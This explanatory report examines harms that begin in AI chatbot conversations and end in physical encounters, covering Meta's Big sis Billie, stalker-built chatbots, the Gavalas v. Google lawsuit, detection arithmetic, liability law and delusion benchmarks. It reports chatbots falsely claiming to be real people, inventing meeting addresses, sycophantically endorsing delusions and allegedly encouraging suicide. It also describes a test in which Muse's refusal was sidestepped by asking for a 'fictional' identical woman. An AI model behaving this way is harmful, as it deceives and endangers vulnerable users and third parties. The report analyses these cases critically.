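# Harms that begin in AI-mediated conversation and end in physical encounters

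## Which harms are meant, and the concepts needed to follow them

This report covers physical encounters that begin in AI-mediated conversation and cause harm. A physical encounter is any event in which a person goes somewhere, meets someone, hands over money or something else, or is attacked because of what software wrote, suggested or arranged. A fall on the way to an appointment counts as much as an assault at it. The report leaves out harms that happen without anyone leaving the house, such as dependence, delusion and isolation, which account for much of the public worry about chatbots.

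AI-mediated conversation can lead to a harmful physical encounter in three ways. A system's messages can prompt a person to go to a place or do something there. A system can introduce two people, one of whom harms the other when they meet. Or a system can act for someone by writing to strangers, booking, paying or hiring, so that people go somewhere in response to its requests.

A chatbot is a program that simulates human conversation. The oldest ones followed scripts. ELIZA, from 1966, imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords. Current ones run on large language models, which compose each reply afresh, and developers sell some of them as companions. *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026), a report by the Congressional Research Service, the research staff of the US Congress, cites a 2026 survey which found that 1 in 10 adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 1 in 25 for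 companionship. Many chatbots play a persona, a named character with a voice and a backstory. A bill before the US Senate, the GUARD Act, counts a chatbot as an AI companion if, among other things, it presents a "persistent identity, persona, or character". The persona matters for physical encounters because a character, unlike a language model, can have a home address, which gives the user somebody to go and see.

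A matching algorithm is software that decides which two people an app introduces to each other, as in dating apps, friend suggestions and ride-hailing. It doesn't have to produce any conversation. An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools as well as answer, for example by sending messages, booking, paying or hiring. It can therefore affect the world without a person first acting on its words, which an ordinary chatbot cannot do.

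### From contact to harm, and who can see it

The cases follow much the same steps. After the first contact, trust grows, over a few minutes with a driver or over months with a chatbot. Then there is a proposal to meet, travel, pay or do something. The person makes the journey or the meeting takes place, and the harm happens there or on the way.

The operator, meaning the company that runs the system, sees some of these steps much better than others. A chatbot company usually has the fullest view of the early steps, since every message passes through its servers and the proposal is in its logs, but it sees nothing of the journey unless the user keeps typing on the way. A dating service knows whom it introduced and can read what they write in its app, but once the two swap phone numbers, it cannot see the trust or the proposal develop. A ride-hailing company has hardly any conversation to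 look at, but it can follow the meeting itself through the phones' locations. An agent's operator can log the message sent or the booking made, but may have little idea why the user wanted it. If a service encrypts chats end to end, only the people talking can read them, and its operator cannot.

The operator mostly learns of the harm itself through a report from a victim, a relative, the police or a journalist. The report comes too late for the person harmed, but it may come early enough to protect the next one, because the operator then knows something about a user or a feature that it did not know before.

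A company may also store conversations that nobody there has read. No staff can read millions of conversations a day, so a company that wants to notice the dangerous ones needs software to flag them. How useful that software is depends on arithmetic that people often get wrong.

### Base rate, precision and recall

The base rate is how often the harm occurs among all the conversations or meetings that a company checks. Recall is the share of real cases that set off an alarm. Precision is the share of alarms that are right:

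precision = true alarms ÷ (true alarms + false alarms)

Written out with base rate *b*, recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f* (the share of harmless conversations that set off an alarm anyway), this becomes:

precision = (*b* × *r*) ÷ (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Suppose, as an invented example, that 1 conversation in 100,000 is heading for a dangerous meeting, and that a detector has 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate. Among 10 million conversations, 100 are real cases, of which the detector finds 90 and misses 10. It also flags 1% of the 9,999,900 harmless conversations, which is 99,999 false alarms. That is about 1,100 false alarms for each true one, a precision of about 0.09%. If a reviewer needs five minutes per alarm, reviewing them all takes about 8,300 hours, nearly all of it spent reading the private conversations of people who were in no danger.

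Better recall barely changes this. A detector that caught all 100 cases would still raise about 1,000 false alarms for each true one. Lowering the false-alarm rate matters more, but it would have to fall to about nine in a million for even half the alarms to be right. The company could also raise the base rate by checking only conversations in which somebody proposes a meeting. If 1 in 1,000 of those is dangerous (again an invented figure), the original detector gives about 11 false alarms per true one. But the check would then miss any dangerous conversation without an explicit proposal.

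Test results can hide the problem. On a test set in which half the conversations are dangerous, this same detector would have a precision of about 99%, solely because the mix of conversations is different.

The precision a company needs depends on how it responds to an alarm. An on-screen reminder that the character is fictional does little harm if the alarm is false, but a call to the police about an innocent person does a great deal. A company that sets its threshold high enough to avoid such calls will miss more real cases.

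### Duty of care, design defect and Section 230

When a case of this kind reaches an American court, the argument tends to turn on one or more of three ideas.

Duty of care is a concept from the law of negligence. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists what a plaintiff must ordinarily prove: that the defendant owed them a duty, that the defendant breached it, that they suffered an injury the law recognises, and that the breach caused the injury. The care required varies. A motorist owes pedestrians reasonable care, while a doctor owes patients the stricter standard of the profession. To prove causation, a plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach, and that the link between them was direct enough, which typically means that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated the injury. Directness is harder to prove when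 the injury happens in a physical encounter, because somebody's own decision to travel, or another person's crime, comes between the company's conduct and the injury. These lawsuits therefore focus on what a company knew beforehand, since an earlier complaint about the same user makes the next attack much harder to call unforeseeable.

A design defect claim concerns the product, so in principle the plaintiff need not show that the company was careless, though in practice many courts judge designs by something close to a negligence standard. The Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014) defines a design defect as a mistake in the design that creates an undue risk, where a safety device or a different design could reasonably have prevented it. Some courts ask whether the product was as safe as its users would expect, but most now ask whether a safer design would have been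 worth the cost. When the claim involves software, a court must first decide whether the software is a "product" at all, since courts long reserved the term for tangible things like cars and drugs. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026) describes how a federal district court handled this question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a chatbot's conversations with an underage user. The court treated the chatbot as a product for claims about defects such as the alleged lack of age verification and reporting mechanisms, but dismissed the parts of the claim that rested on what the characters expressed. That gives plaintiffs a strong reason to base their claims on missing features rather than harmful sentences. The ruling decided only whether the claims could go forward, and according to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the parties settled before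 the court reached the merits.

Section 230 is the US law that protects online services from being treated as the publisher of what their users post. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) sets out three conditions for protection: the defendant provides or uses an online service, the claim treats it as the publisher or speaker, and the information came from someone else. A company loses the protection for content it developed itself or if it materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. Most courts have extended the protection to "neutral" algorithms that sort the disputed content the same way as other content. Claims that a service failed to warn people have fared better than most, and claims about flawed design have had mixed results. These rules matter for matching services, where a dangerous user writes the profile and the company's software decides who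 sees it.

Section 230 fits chatbots badly because the company's own model generates the text. In October 2025 Fortune (2025) reported that no court had definitively settled whether the statute covers them, and quoted the view that its protections "almost certainly do not extend to AI-generated content". The law firm Boies Schiller Flexner observes that Section 230 has not been central to the injury suits against AI companies so far, and that the companies have relied instead on the First Amendment, which protects speech. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in *California v. Meta* that a company that loses its Section 230 argument in the trial court cannot appeal immediately and must first go on defending the suit. In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation,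 a digital-rights group, Cope (2026) objects that the cost of doing so will fall on small services as well as on Meta and push them to take down lawful speech.

### What incident collections can show

The base rate in the worked example was invented because nobody has published a real one, and the public collections of AI incidents cannot be used to estimate it. The best known, the AI Incident Database, records what its editors call "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. Volunteers and editors submit press reports, which the editors group into numbered incidents. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) counted 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in March 2025, and warned that sampling bias heavily affects any statistics drawn from them. For example, the database's leaderboard credits one editor with 902 new incidents, while all anonymous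 submitters together come second with 156. The count of chatbot incidents may therefore double because there is more harm, because the press is more interested, or because an editor has more time.

Even someone who reported incidents perfectly would struggle to count repeated harms. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that one system can fail many people in nearly the same way, and that reports often lack the details needed to tell the events apart. If a system has millions of users a month, even a small probability of failure can affect thousands of them, and the press may notice only one case.

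The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a more automated collection. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and passes on events tagged with AI-related concepts. Language models then sort these into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly have led to harm) and unrelated news. The OECD does not verify the articles and expects to capture only some of what happens. An article that appears more than four days after an event is likely to be recorded as a separate event. The OECD's description gives two different figures for the number of incidents and hazards collected each day, around 10 and around 30.

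The two collections can make the same event look quite different. Thongbue Wongbandue, a cognitively impaired man from New Jersey, died after a fall on his way to meet a Meta chatbot persona. The AI Incident Database's *Big sis Billie* page lists the death as one incident with a single report, by Reuters, and uses "reportedly" or "allegedly" in nearly every clause. The OECD's *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured by Meta AI Chatbot* groups dozens of articles under one event, with a machine-written label that includes the claim that the chatbot "directly contributed to the man's death". Those articles appeared within a few days of one investigation, so they shouldn't be counted as separate confirmations. The label is a language model's interpretation of press coverage and doesn't establish what caused the death.

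So an entry is decent evidence that something happened and that journalists linked it to an AI system. It can't show how often such harms occur, because the collections don't count the conversations and meetings that ended well. It usually doesn't show what the operator knew either. The aviation databases that inspired the AI Incident Database rely on investigators with access to the wreckage, but Richards and colleagues found that only 5.8% of new AI incidents had any formal response from a developer or deployer since the editors began recording such responses.

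The OECD's monitor probably also covers the three routes unevenly. A news story about a man who sets out to meet a chatbot is necessarily about AI. But if a dating app's algorithm introduces a woman to a rapist, reporters will treat it as a crime story, and the monitor has no reason to pick it up unless they mention the algorithm.

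## Meta's chatbot Big sis Billie, which gave a man an address to visit

Thongbue Wongbandue, whose death the two incident collections present differently, was 76 and lived in Piscataway, New Jersey. Friends called him Bue. He had come to the United States from Thailand, washed dishes to pay for an engineering degree, and stayed in the restaurant trade. He had a stroke in 2017 and recovered physically, but his family says he never regained the focus to work in a professional kitchen. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife Linda booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away.

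Nearly everything the public knows about the case comes from a Reuters investigation, *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025). Bue's family gave Reuters the transcript of his chats, about a thousand words long, so there is good evidence of what appeared on his screen. The account of the day he left home comes mostly from the family, because the local police did not answer Reuters' questions.

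### The conversation

Big sis Billie was a chatbot on Facebook Messenger. Meta made it itself, though users create most of the chatbots on its platforms from a template. It was a variant of Billie, a cheerful older sister who gave advice, which Meta launched in autumn 2023 with the likeness of Kendall Jenner, a model and reality-TV star. The original Billie was one of 28 such characters, which Meta deleted within a year and called a learning experience. The company kept the variant, which had a different woman's picture but the same opening line, introducing Billie as "your older sister and confidante".

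Bue's first message was the letter "T", apparently a typo. Billie's replies were flirtatious and, according to his daughter Julie, all ended in heart emojis. Bue addressed Billie as a sister and suggested that she visit him in the United States, where he would show her a wonderful time. The chatbot asked whether he meant "a sisterly sleepover" or something more. In often garbled messages, he said that he had had a stroke, was confused, and liked her. Horwitz found no request from Bue for romantic role-play in the transcript.

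When Bue wrote that he was not going to die before he met Billie, the chatbot professed feelings "beyond just sisterly love". This seems to have unsettled him, and he suggested they wait and meet first. The chatbot proposed a trip to New Jersey that weekend, but Bue offered to travel instead. The chatbot then said Billie was a 20-minute drive away, just across the river from New Jersey, and offered to leave the apartment door unlocked for him. He wrote that he was going to have a heart attack and asked repeatedly whether she was real. The chatbot replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" When he asked where she lived, it gave him an apartment address at 123 Main Street in New York City and a door code, and asked whether to expect a kiss.

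Bue had talked of a visit before the chatbot did, and he asked for the address, so a rule that barred only unprompted invitations might not have applied. The chatbot turned a friendly remark into a romantic appointment and then gave a false answer when he doubted it.

### The journey

On the morning of 25 March 2025, Bue began packing to visit a friend in New York. Linda knew he hadn't lived there for decades and thought someone meant to rob him. She put Julie on the phone to him, took him on an errand to the hardware store, got him talking to the neighbours, and finally hid his phone. In the early evening his son called the police. The officers told Linda they couldn't stop him from leaving, but they persuaded him to carry an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, in his jacket.

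Bue set off for the station at 8:45 p.m., jogging and pulling a suitcase. The family watched the AirTag travel about two miles and stop beside a car park at Rutgers University soon after 9:15. He had fallen and injured his head and neck, and he wasn't breathing when the ambulance arrived. Doctors restored his pulse but found he was brain dead. His family took him off life support, and he died on 28 March. The death certificate gives the cause as "blunt force injuries of the neck".

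The family found the messages the next day, when they opened Messenger. Until then they had argued with Bue about the risk of being robbed, and couldn't tell him that nobody was waiting in New York because they didn't know it. Meta had the invitation in its logs but couldn't see that he was travelling, and there is no sign that anyone at the company had read the conversation.

The chatbot's invitation is why a frail man was hurrying through the dark with a suitcase, but it doesn't fully explain his fall, which could have happened on the way to any train. This would be the weak point of the family's case in a negligence suit. They would probably have to argue that an operator could foresee some accident of this kind once its chatbot sent a confused man out at night, even if not this particular one.

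### The signals on his screen, and the rules behind them

A notice at the top of the chat said that the messages were generated by AI and that some might be inaccurate or inappropriate, but Billie's first few messages pushed it off the screen. The profile picture stayed visible with a blue check mark beside it, as did "AI" in smaller type under the name. Meta says the check mark signals that a profile is authentic. Here that presumably means the account really is Meta's Billie, but a man wondering whether Billie was a real woman could easily take it to mean that she was.

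The chat also appeared in Bue's inbox just above his conversations with family and with friends in Thailand. Facebook was his main social outlet outside the home, and he often stayed up late messaging people many time zones away. Alison Lee, a former researcher in Meta's Responsible AI division, told Horwitz that putting chatbots among users' direct messages "adds an extra layer of anthropomorphization" because users have learned to treat that space as personal.

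Meta set out what its chatbots could acceptably produce in "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a document of more than 200 pages for its staff and contractors. Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), a reprint of a companion Reuters story, reports that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the document. The standards allowed a chatbot to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child. They also allowed it to give false information, because no policy required accuracy. Horwitz found nothing in the document that restricted chatbots from telling users that they were real people or from proposing to meet them.

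The standards set no limit on a chatbot inviting a user to a stranger's apartment, and it's hard to put this omission down to a lack of detail. They covered requests for a topless picture of Taylor Swift, which a chatbot could deflect with a picture of her holding an enormous fish. They also barred definitive legal, medical or financial advice in words such as "I recommend". So the drafters had considered that a chatbot's words might lead a user to act, at least in those fields.

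Current and former employees told Reuters that the rules came from a push to increase engagement. According to two people familiar with the meetings, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg scolded product managers for moving too cautiously on digital companions and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta had no comment on that. If the employees are right, Meta intended the chatbot to flirt as it did with Bue, and nobody had ruled out invitations like the one he received.

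Under the reasoning in *Garcia*, a claim about the vanishing notice or the check mark could probably go forward as a claim about the product's features. A claim about "I'm REAL," the words that mattered most to Bue, looks more like the complaints the judge dismissed, which were about what characters expressed. Section 230 would probably not help Meta much, because the company made both the persona and the model.

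### What Meta changed

Meta declined to comment on Bue's death or on why its chatbots may tell users that they are real people. It told Horwitz that the persona was not Jenner and didn't claim to be, though the family had not complained about that. Andy Stone, a spokesman, confirmed that the standards were authentic. After Reuters asked about them, Meta removed the passages that allowed flirtation and romantic role-play with children. Stone called those passages erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies, and acknowledged that the company had enforced its ban on sexual role-play with minors inconsistently. Meta kept the provisions on false information and on romantic role-play with adults. It was still revising the standards and declined to give Reuters the new version.

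Four months after the death, a Reuters reporter chatted with Big sis Billie and other Meta personas. They still presented themselves as possible love interests unless the user firmly refused. They often suggested meeting in person, unprompted, and assured the user that they were real. Billie invited the reporter to a real rooftop bar near Penn Station in Manhattan. The test shows that Bue's conversation was not an isolated case, but Horwitz doesn't give the number of chats, so it can't show how common the behaviour was. He also doesn't establish when Meta first learned of the death, so the test is weak evidence that the company ignored it.

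Meta's later changes have mostly concerned minors. It blocked its chatbots from having romantic and self-harm conversations with teenagers, according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens*. *Meta AI adds additional safety measures* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company began alerting parents when a child's chats turned to suicide or self-harm. *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in October it let parents see the topics their children raise with Meta AI, though not the conversations. Either tool might have helped Bue's wife and children, but both are for parents of minors, and he was an adult.

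Meta has taken the opposite approach with adults. Its personal AI agent, Muse, will exchange sexually explicit messages. According to the Taiwanese news report *Muse成人對話引爭議，Meta區分私密聊天與社群推廣* (林, 2026), Meta told the magazine WIRED that adults can choose adult conversation and that it doesn't block what it regards as lawful adult behaviour. Muse's terms require users to be at least 18, and forbid intimate images of people who haven't consented and violations of other people's privacy. In November Meta added speech and animated faces (*Give Your Muse a Voice*, 2026). An age limit of 18 doesn't protect a confused man of 76, and a voice would presumably make a persona more convincing to him.

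### Would a notice have stopped him?

Legislators have mostly responded to such chatbots by requiring companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine. Horwitz describes New York's rule, which requires a chatbot to disclose this at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours. Maine also requires disclosure. Bue lived in New Jersey and died before the New York law took effect in November 2025, but his transcript is still a fair test of disclosure.

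The notice at the start would have added little, because Meta had already given him one. Meta's notice described only how the messages were produced, and a stricter one might say that no human is writing. If the chat stretched over several days, the rule might also have required the notice each time he resumed it, rather than only once at the top of the Messenger thread. The three-hour reminder would almost certainly have come too late. A thousand words take about five minutes to read, and even a slow typist could get from "T" to the door code well within three hours.

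California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, protects adults less than New York's law does. It requires the operator of a companion chatbot to state clearly that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was. Operators must give reminders every three hours only to users they know are minors. Under this law, Meta could have argued that a reasonable person would have noticed the letters "AI" and that Bue's confusion came from his stroke. His family could have answered that a reasonable person, told "I'm REAL", might believe it. SB 243 lets people injured by a violation sue the operator, so a court could settle that argument.

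Research on whether such notices work is mixed and fits Bue's situation poorly. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, reported that his secretary had watched him build the program for months and still asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. In an experiment published in 2025, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues gave Americans policy arguments written by AI. Readers mostly believed the AI labels, but the labels didn't make the arguments less persuasive. Yin, Jia and Wakslak found in 2024 that people felt less heard by a message once they learned that an AI had written it. A label may therefore weaken the feeling of a relationship without making people doubt the content. But both experiments used short exchanges in which nothing contradicted the label, and neither involved people with dementia or long attachments to a chatbot.

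Billie contradicted the label in Bue's chat that identified it as an AI. Bue doubted Billie, whether because of the label's small letters or his own good sense, and asked more than once whether it was real. Julie thinks a truthful answer would probably have deterred him, and asked, "Why did it have to lie?" Repeating the notice would still have left him to choose between Meta's statement and Billie's, and he trusted Billie.

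A rule against chatbots claiming to be human would address that moment directly. The GUARD Act, as senators introduced it in October 2025, would forbid the claim and require chatbots to remind users every 30 minutes that they are not human. Canada's Bill C-34 lists posing as human among harmful behaviours. The Rithm Project, the nonprofit where Lee now works, advises designers of children's chatbots against characters that pretend to be real people or claim a special connection with the user. Applied to adults, such a rule would probably have helped Bue more than any timed reminder. It would still have depended on him asking whether the chatbot was real and remembering the answer that night.

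### Forbidding the invitation

The other approach is to stop the chatbot from inviting users anywhere. Without an address, Bue would have had nowhere to take a train to, whatever he believed about Billie.

A rule against such invitations would do better to target the persona's promise to be at the meeting place. Software can't keep that promise, so outside fiction it is always false. A ban on false addresses would still allow the rooftop bar, which is a real place. A ban on unprompted invitations might miss Bue's case, since he spoke of a visit first, and a ban on naming places would stop a chatbot from recommending a restaurant. Detecting a chatbot's false promise is also easier than detecting a human predator, because most people who propose to meet do so innocently.

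Fiction is the serious difficulty, because people ask chatbots for romances and adventures, and characters in those stories often arrange to meet. A company could let the story run and interrupt it when the user seems to be stepping outside it, for instance by asking whether the character is real, where exactly it lives, or which train to take. Bue's transcript contains the first two questions. Software would often misjudge this, but false alarms would do little harm if the response were one sentence saying that the character doesn't exist and nobody is at the address. At the earlier example's rate of 1,100 false alarms for each true one, the company would spoil 1,100 moments of role-play for each correct warning, but no reviewer would need to read anything and the company wouldn't call the police.

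A written rule wouldn't be enough by itself. According to Stone, Meta's policies already prohibited sexual role-play with minors while the standards gave examples of it, and enforcement was uneven. To make the rule effective, legislators would have to require companies to test whether their chatbots comply with it. Companies could start with the Reuters reporter's method of chatting with the persona to see whether it proposed a meeting.

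### When the address is real

The address Billie gave the man was invented and nobody was there, so the only danger was in the journey. When a chatbot gives out a real person's address, the visitor may be a danger to that person.

James Florence, an IT worker from Massachusetts, built chatbots of that sort. He pleaded guilty in April 2025 to seven counts of cyberstalking and one of possessing child sexual abuse material. He admits in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025) that he used one woman's name, image and personal information to create at least three chatbots on two platforms between about September 2023 and July 2024. If a user asked where she lived, the chatbot could give her real home address, followed by "Why don't you come over?" 404 Media's *Stalker Allegedly Created AI Chatbot on NSFW Platform*, which drew on court records from the time of his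 arrest, identifies her as a professor.

The agreed facts don't establish that anybody came to the woman's home, although some accounts describe the chatbots as sending strangers there. They state what the chatbot *could* answer, which the investigator's affidavit, as 404 Media quotes it, bases on subscriber records and a conversation with a chatbot administrator. The woman did receive dozens of distressing texts, emails and calls from people she didn't know. But Florence had also posted her details and doctored images of her on at least 15 websites, so nobody can tell how many of those people had used her chatbot. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, similarly states in *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* that the chatbots would disclose to strangers how to contact or find her. On 23 July 2025, the judge sentenced Florence to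 nine years in prison, followed by ten years of supervised release.

Florence had been impersonating women long before he had chatbots. In 2017 he posted an advertisement in the casual-sex section of Craigslist, a classified-ads site, that seemed to come from the same victim. A stalker who posts an advertisement must keep up the pretence himself when someone replies, but a chatbot can do this for him with many strangers at once, even while he is asleep.

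Telling users that they are talking to a machine would barely have helped the woman whose address was in the persona of Florence's chatbot. People on a site for sexual chatbots know what they're using, and a man who knows that the character is artificial can still wonder whether the address is real, and go and look. A ban on chatbots promising to be at an address doesn't quite cover her case either. She needed the platform to keep her address out of the persona. One of the sites, crushon.ai, had a rule against images of real people, including people whom the user knows personally, but Florence's chatbot was there anyway. The site didn't answer 404 Media's request for comment.

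I think checking for a full home address when a user creates a persona is more promising than reading the conversations afterwards, because there are far fewer personas than chats and fictional characters rarely need a full address. The check would inconvenience some novelists, and it would miss a user who supplied the address later in some other form, so the platform would also need a quick way for people to get chatbots that portray them taken down.

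A persona can also copy a real person without giving an address. *No One Is Like This* (Cole, 2026) describes a test of Muse by Vanniall, an adult performer whose fans had told her that they practised talking to her with chatbots. Posing as a fan, Vanniall asked Muse to play Vanniall at a convention and never to refuse anything. Muse declined. It also declined to infer consent from her professional work, replying that "Her work boundaries aren't personal consent to this roleplay." But it agreed to create a "fictional" woman identical to her, who went along with every advance. The scene resembled a real incident in which a fan tried to pull Vanniall towards the bathrooms and let go only when she mentioned security. This was a single test by someone looking for the failure, and Cole doesn't link any assault to a rehearsal with a chatbot. However, the safeguard protected only Vanniall's name,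 and a fan like the one she played could meet her at a real convention.

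## The lawsuit over Gemini and a user sent to a site near Miami airport

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Jupiter, Florida, also set out to meet a chatbot, but it sent him to real places, and he went armed. He died by suicide on 2 October 2025. His father Joel sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet, on 4 March 2026 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. *Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) calls *Gavalas v. Google* the first case of its kind over Gemini, Google's chatbot. The public knows about the conversations mostly from the father's complaint, which quotes extracts, omits the full transcripts, and has not yet been tested in court.

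### What the family alleges

The Miami Herald's *Lawsuit* (2026) describes the complaint in detail. Gavalas began using Gemini in August 2025 for video games, shopping and travel. On 12 August he switched to Gemini Live, a voice mode that responds to emotion in the user's voice, and told the chatbot that night that it was "way too real". The next day Google introduced a feature that let Gemini remember past conversations. Two days later he began paying $250 a month for a plan that included Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's most capable model.

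The chatbot then adopted a romantic persona that Gavalas had allegedly never asked for. According to The Decoder's *Google faces wrongful death suit*, which draws partly on transcripts seen by the Wall Street Journal, he named it Xia and it called him its husband. The chatbot told him that federal agents were watching him and that his father was a foreign intelligence asset. He came to believe that it was conscious and trapped in a warehouse near Miami's airport.

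In late September, Gemini allegedly gave Gavalas a first "mission", which was to drive 90 minutes to a storage centre near the airport, intercept a humanoid robot that would become the chatbot's body, and stage an accident that would leave no evidence. The companies and locations were real. When Gavalas arrived, the chatbot welcomed him to Miami and told him it was time to begin, but no truck carrying a robot came. On 1 October it sent him back to the same place, where he tried and failed to get into a room that supposedly held its body. The next day, at home, he wrote that he was terrified of dying. His father alleges that the chatbot encouraged him to go through with killing himself.

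If an ordinary delivery truck had pulled in at the wrong moment, its driver could have been in danger, whereas the invented address in Bue's case put only Bue at risk. The operators' logs also differed. Meta couldn't see Bue's journey, but Gavalas was still talking to Gemini when he reached the storage centre, and he had uploaded photos of knives and a video of himself crying and professing his love. The family alleges that Google's systems flagged his account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content and that the company never restricted it. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told O'Brien it wasn't clear whether the most alarming conversations ever reached a human reviewer.

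### How a role-play can arrive at a real address

A language model writes each reply as a plausible continuation of the text before it. In this case, that text would have included the current conversation and whatever the memory feature retrieved from earlier ones. After hundreds of messages about two lovers hiding from federal agents, another message from the lover is a far more plausible continuation than a suggestion to see a doctor.

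Models also learn to agree too much during training, because developers adjust them partly according to people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. Researchers call this sycophancy. If a user wonders whether a passing car is following him, both the story and the training favour a reply that says it is. The complaint describes such an exchange, in which Gemini claimed to have traced a licence plate and told Gavalas that the people watching him had followed him home.

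The real addresses are unsurprising, since a thriller set in Miami needs locations and a model's training data contain many real ones. When the robot didn't arrive, a second mission explained its absence and continued the story. A reader of fiction would take that as a plot twist, but someone who believed the story would see the robot's absence as part of it instead of evidence that it was false.

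All of this can happen without a model that has wants, but it does involve choices by the developer. Joel Gavalas alleges that Google put following instructions and staying in character ahead of safety. He also alleges that his son asked whether this was a "role playing experience" and that Gemini answered no. Telling the son that he was talking to a machine, as the disclosure laws require, would not have settled that question, because he already knew Xia was an AI and his delusion was that the AI was conscious.

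### Google's reply and the state of the case

In *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit*, Google offers its sympathies and says Gemini told Gavalas it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times. It also says it designed Gemini not to encourage violence or suggest self-harm, and that its models generally do well in such conversations but "are not perfect". A representative told the Miami Herald that the conversation was fantasy role-playing.

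The family says that nothing intervened. Fortune (2026) quotes the complaint's allegation that no self-harm detection was triggered when Gavalas needed it. Both accounts could be partly right, if the model wrote out the hotline's number and no separate system ever interrupted. But if Gemini referred him to a hotline many times, as Google says, then something in its software had repeatedly picked up signs of danger, and the family can ask why the story resumed each time. The full transcripts would show when the referrals came. A referral in early September would be a weak defence against what the chatbot allegedly wrote on 2 October.

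Google asked the judge to dismiss the case in mid-May 2026. It argued that the claims mention design but rest on the chatbot's output, and that product liability law, made for tangible things, doesn't suit ideas and their effect on listeners (MLex, *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide*, 2026). In June the family replied that Gemini's outputs "are not speech at all" and that a company can't sell a dangerous product just because it mimics human language (MLex, *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue*, 2026). In its July brief, the latest reported step, Google described its decisions about when Gemini should refuse to respond as editorial judgments and accused the plaintiffs of seeking "forced censorship" (MLex, *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case*, 2026).

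The argument about refusals has the widest consequences, because nearly every safeguard proposed for these conversations involves the model refusing to play along at some point. If a judge accepts that decisions about when to refuse are protected editing, legislators would also have trouble requiring those safeguards. The judge in *Garcia* declined to rule on whether a chatbot's output is speech, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. Her distinction between features and expression would probably favour the family on the 38 flags that allegedly led to no action, and Google on the content of the missions. Besides money, the suit seeks an order requiring Google to add safety features around suicide, according to a Guardian report reproduced by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

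### Experiments on models and delusions

Researchers have found that models generally behave this way, though to very different degrees. In 2025 Joshua Au Yeung and colleagues tested eight models on 16 scripted 12-turn conversations in which a simulated user's delusion gradually grew. The models offered a safety intervention in only about a third of the turns that called for one.

Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, used real conversations. They took 589 stretches of up to 20 messages from the chats of 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. For each message that a user had sent, they gave a model the conversation up to that point and had it write the next reply. Another model, GPT-5.1, judged whether the reply showed a particular behaviour from a list of 16, which includes endorsing a delusion, professing love and, on the protective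 side, discouraging self-harm. Some of the results were:

| Source of the replies | Delusion-linked behaviour | Facilitating harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original chats | 86.2% | 11.7% |
| Grok 4.20 (non-reasoning) | 70.0% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56.0% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | under 1% |

The percentages are high because the researchers deliberately chose conversations that had gone wrong, so they don't measure how often ordinary chats go this way. The selection also makes every model they tested look better by comparison with the original replies. GPT-4o wrote most of those replies, yet it scored much lower when it answered the same messages again. That second run is the fairer baseline, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model in the lawsuit, did worse than GPT-4o did there. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the most sycophantic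 model in the test, at 37.6%. GPT-5.1's judgments matched those of human annotators about 78% of the time, so small gaps between models mean little, but the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 is far too big to dismiss for that reason. Newer models weren't reliably better, as GPT-4o did worse on delusions than the older GPT-4 Turbo.

Three kinds of study provide evidence that long conversations make things worse. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages. Claims of sentience and declarations of romantic interest were both much more common in longer conversations, but people who are falling in love with a chatbot may simply talk to it for longer.

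*AI Psychosis* (2026) allows a cleaner comparison because it used simulated users. Delusion-related language rose turn by turn among those prone to it (average slope 0.021 on the study's own scale) and fell in a control group (−0.018). Chatbots may therefore amplify an existing tendency more than they create one. But the simulated users were language models, which may go along with a chatbot more readily than a person would.

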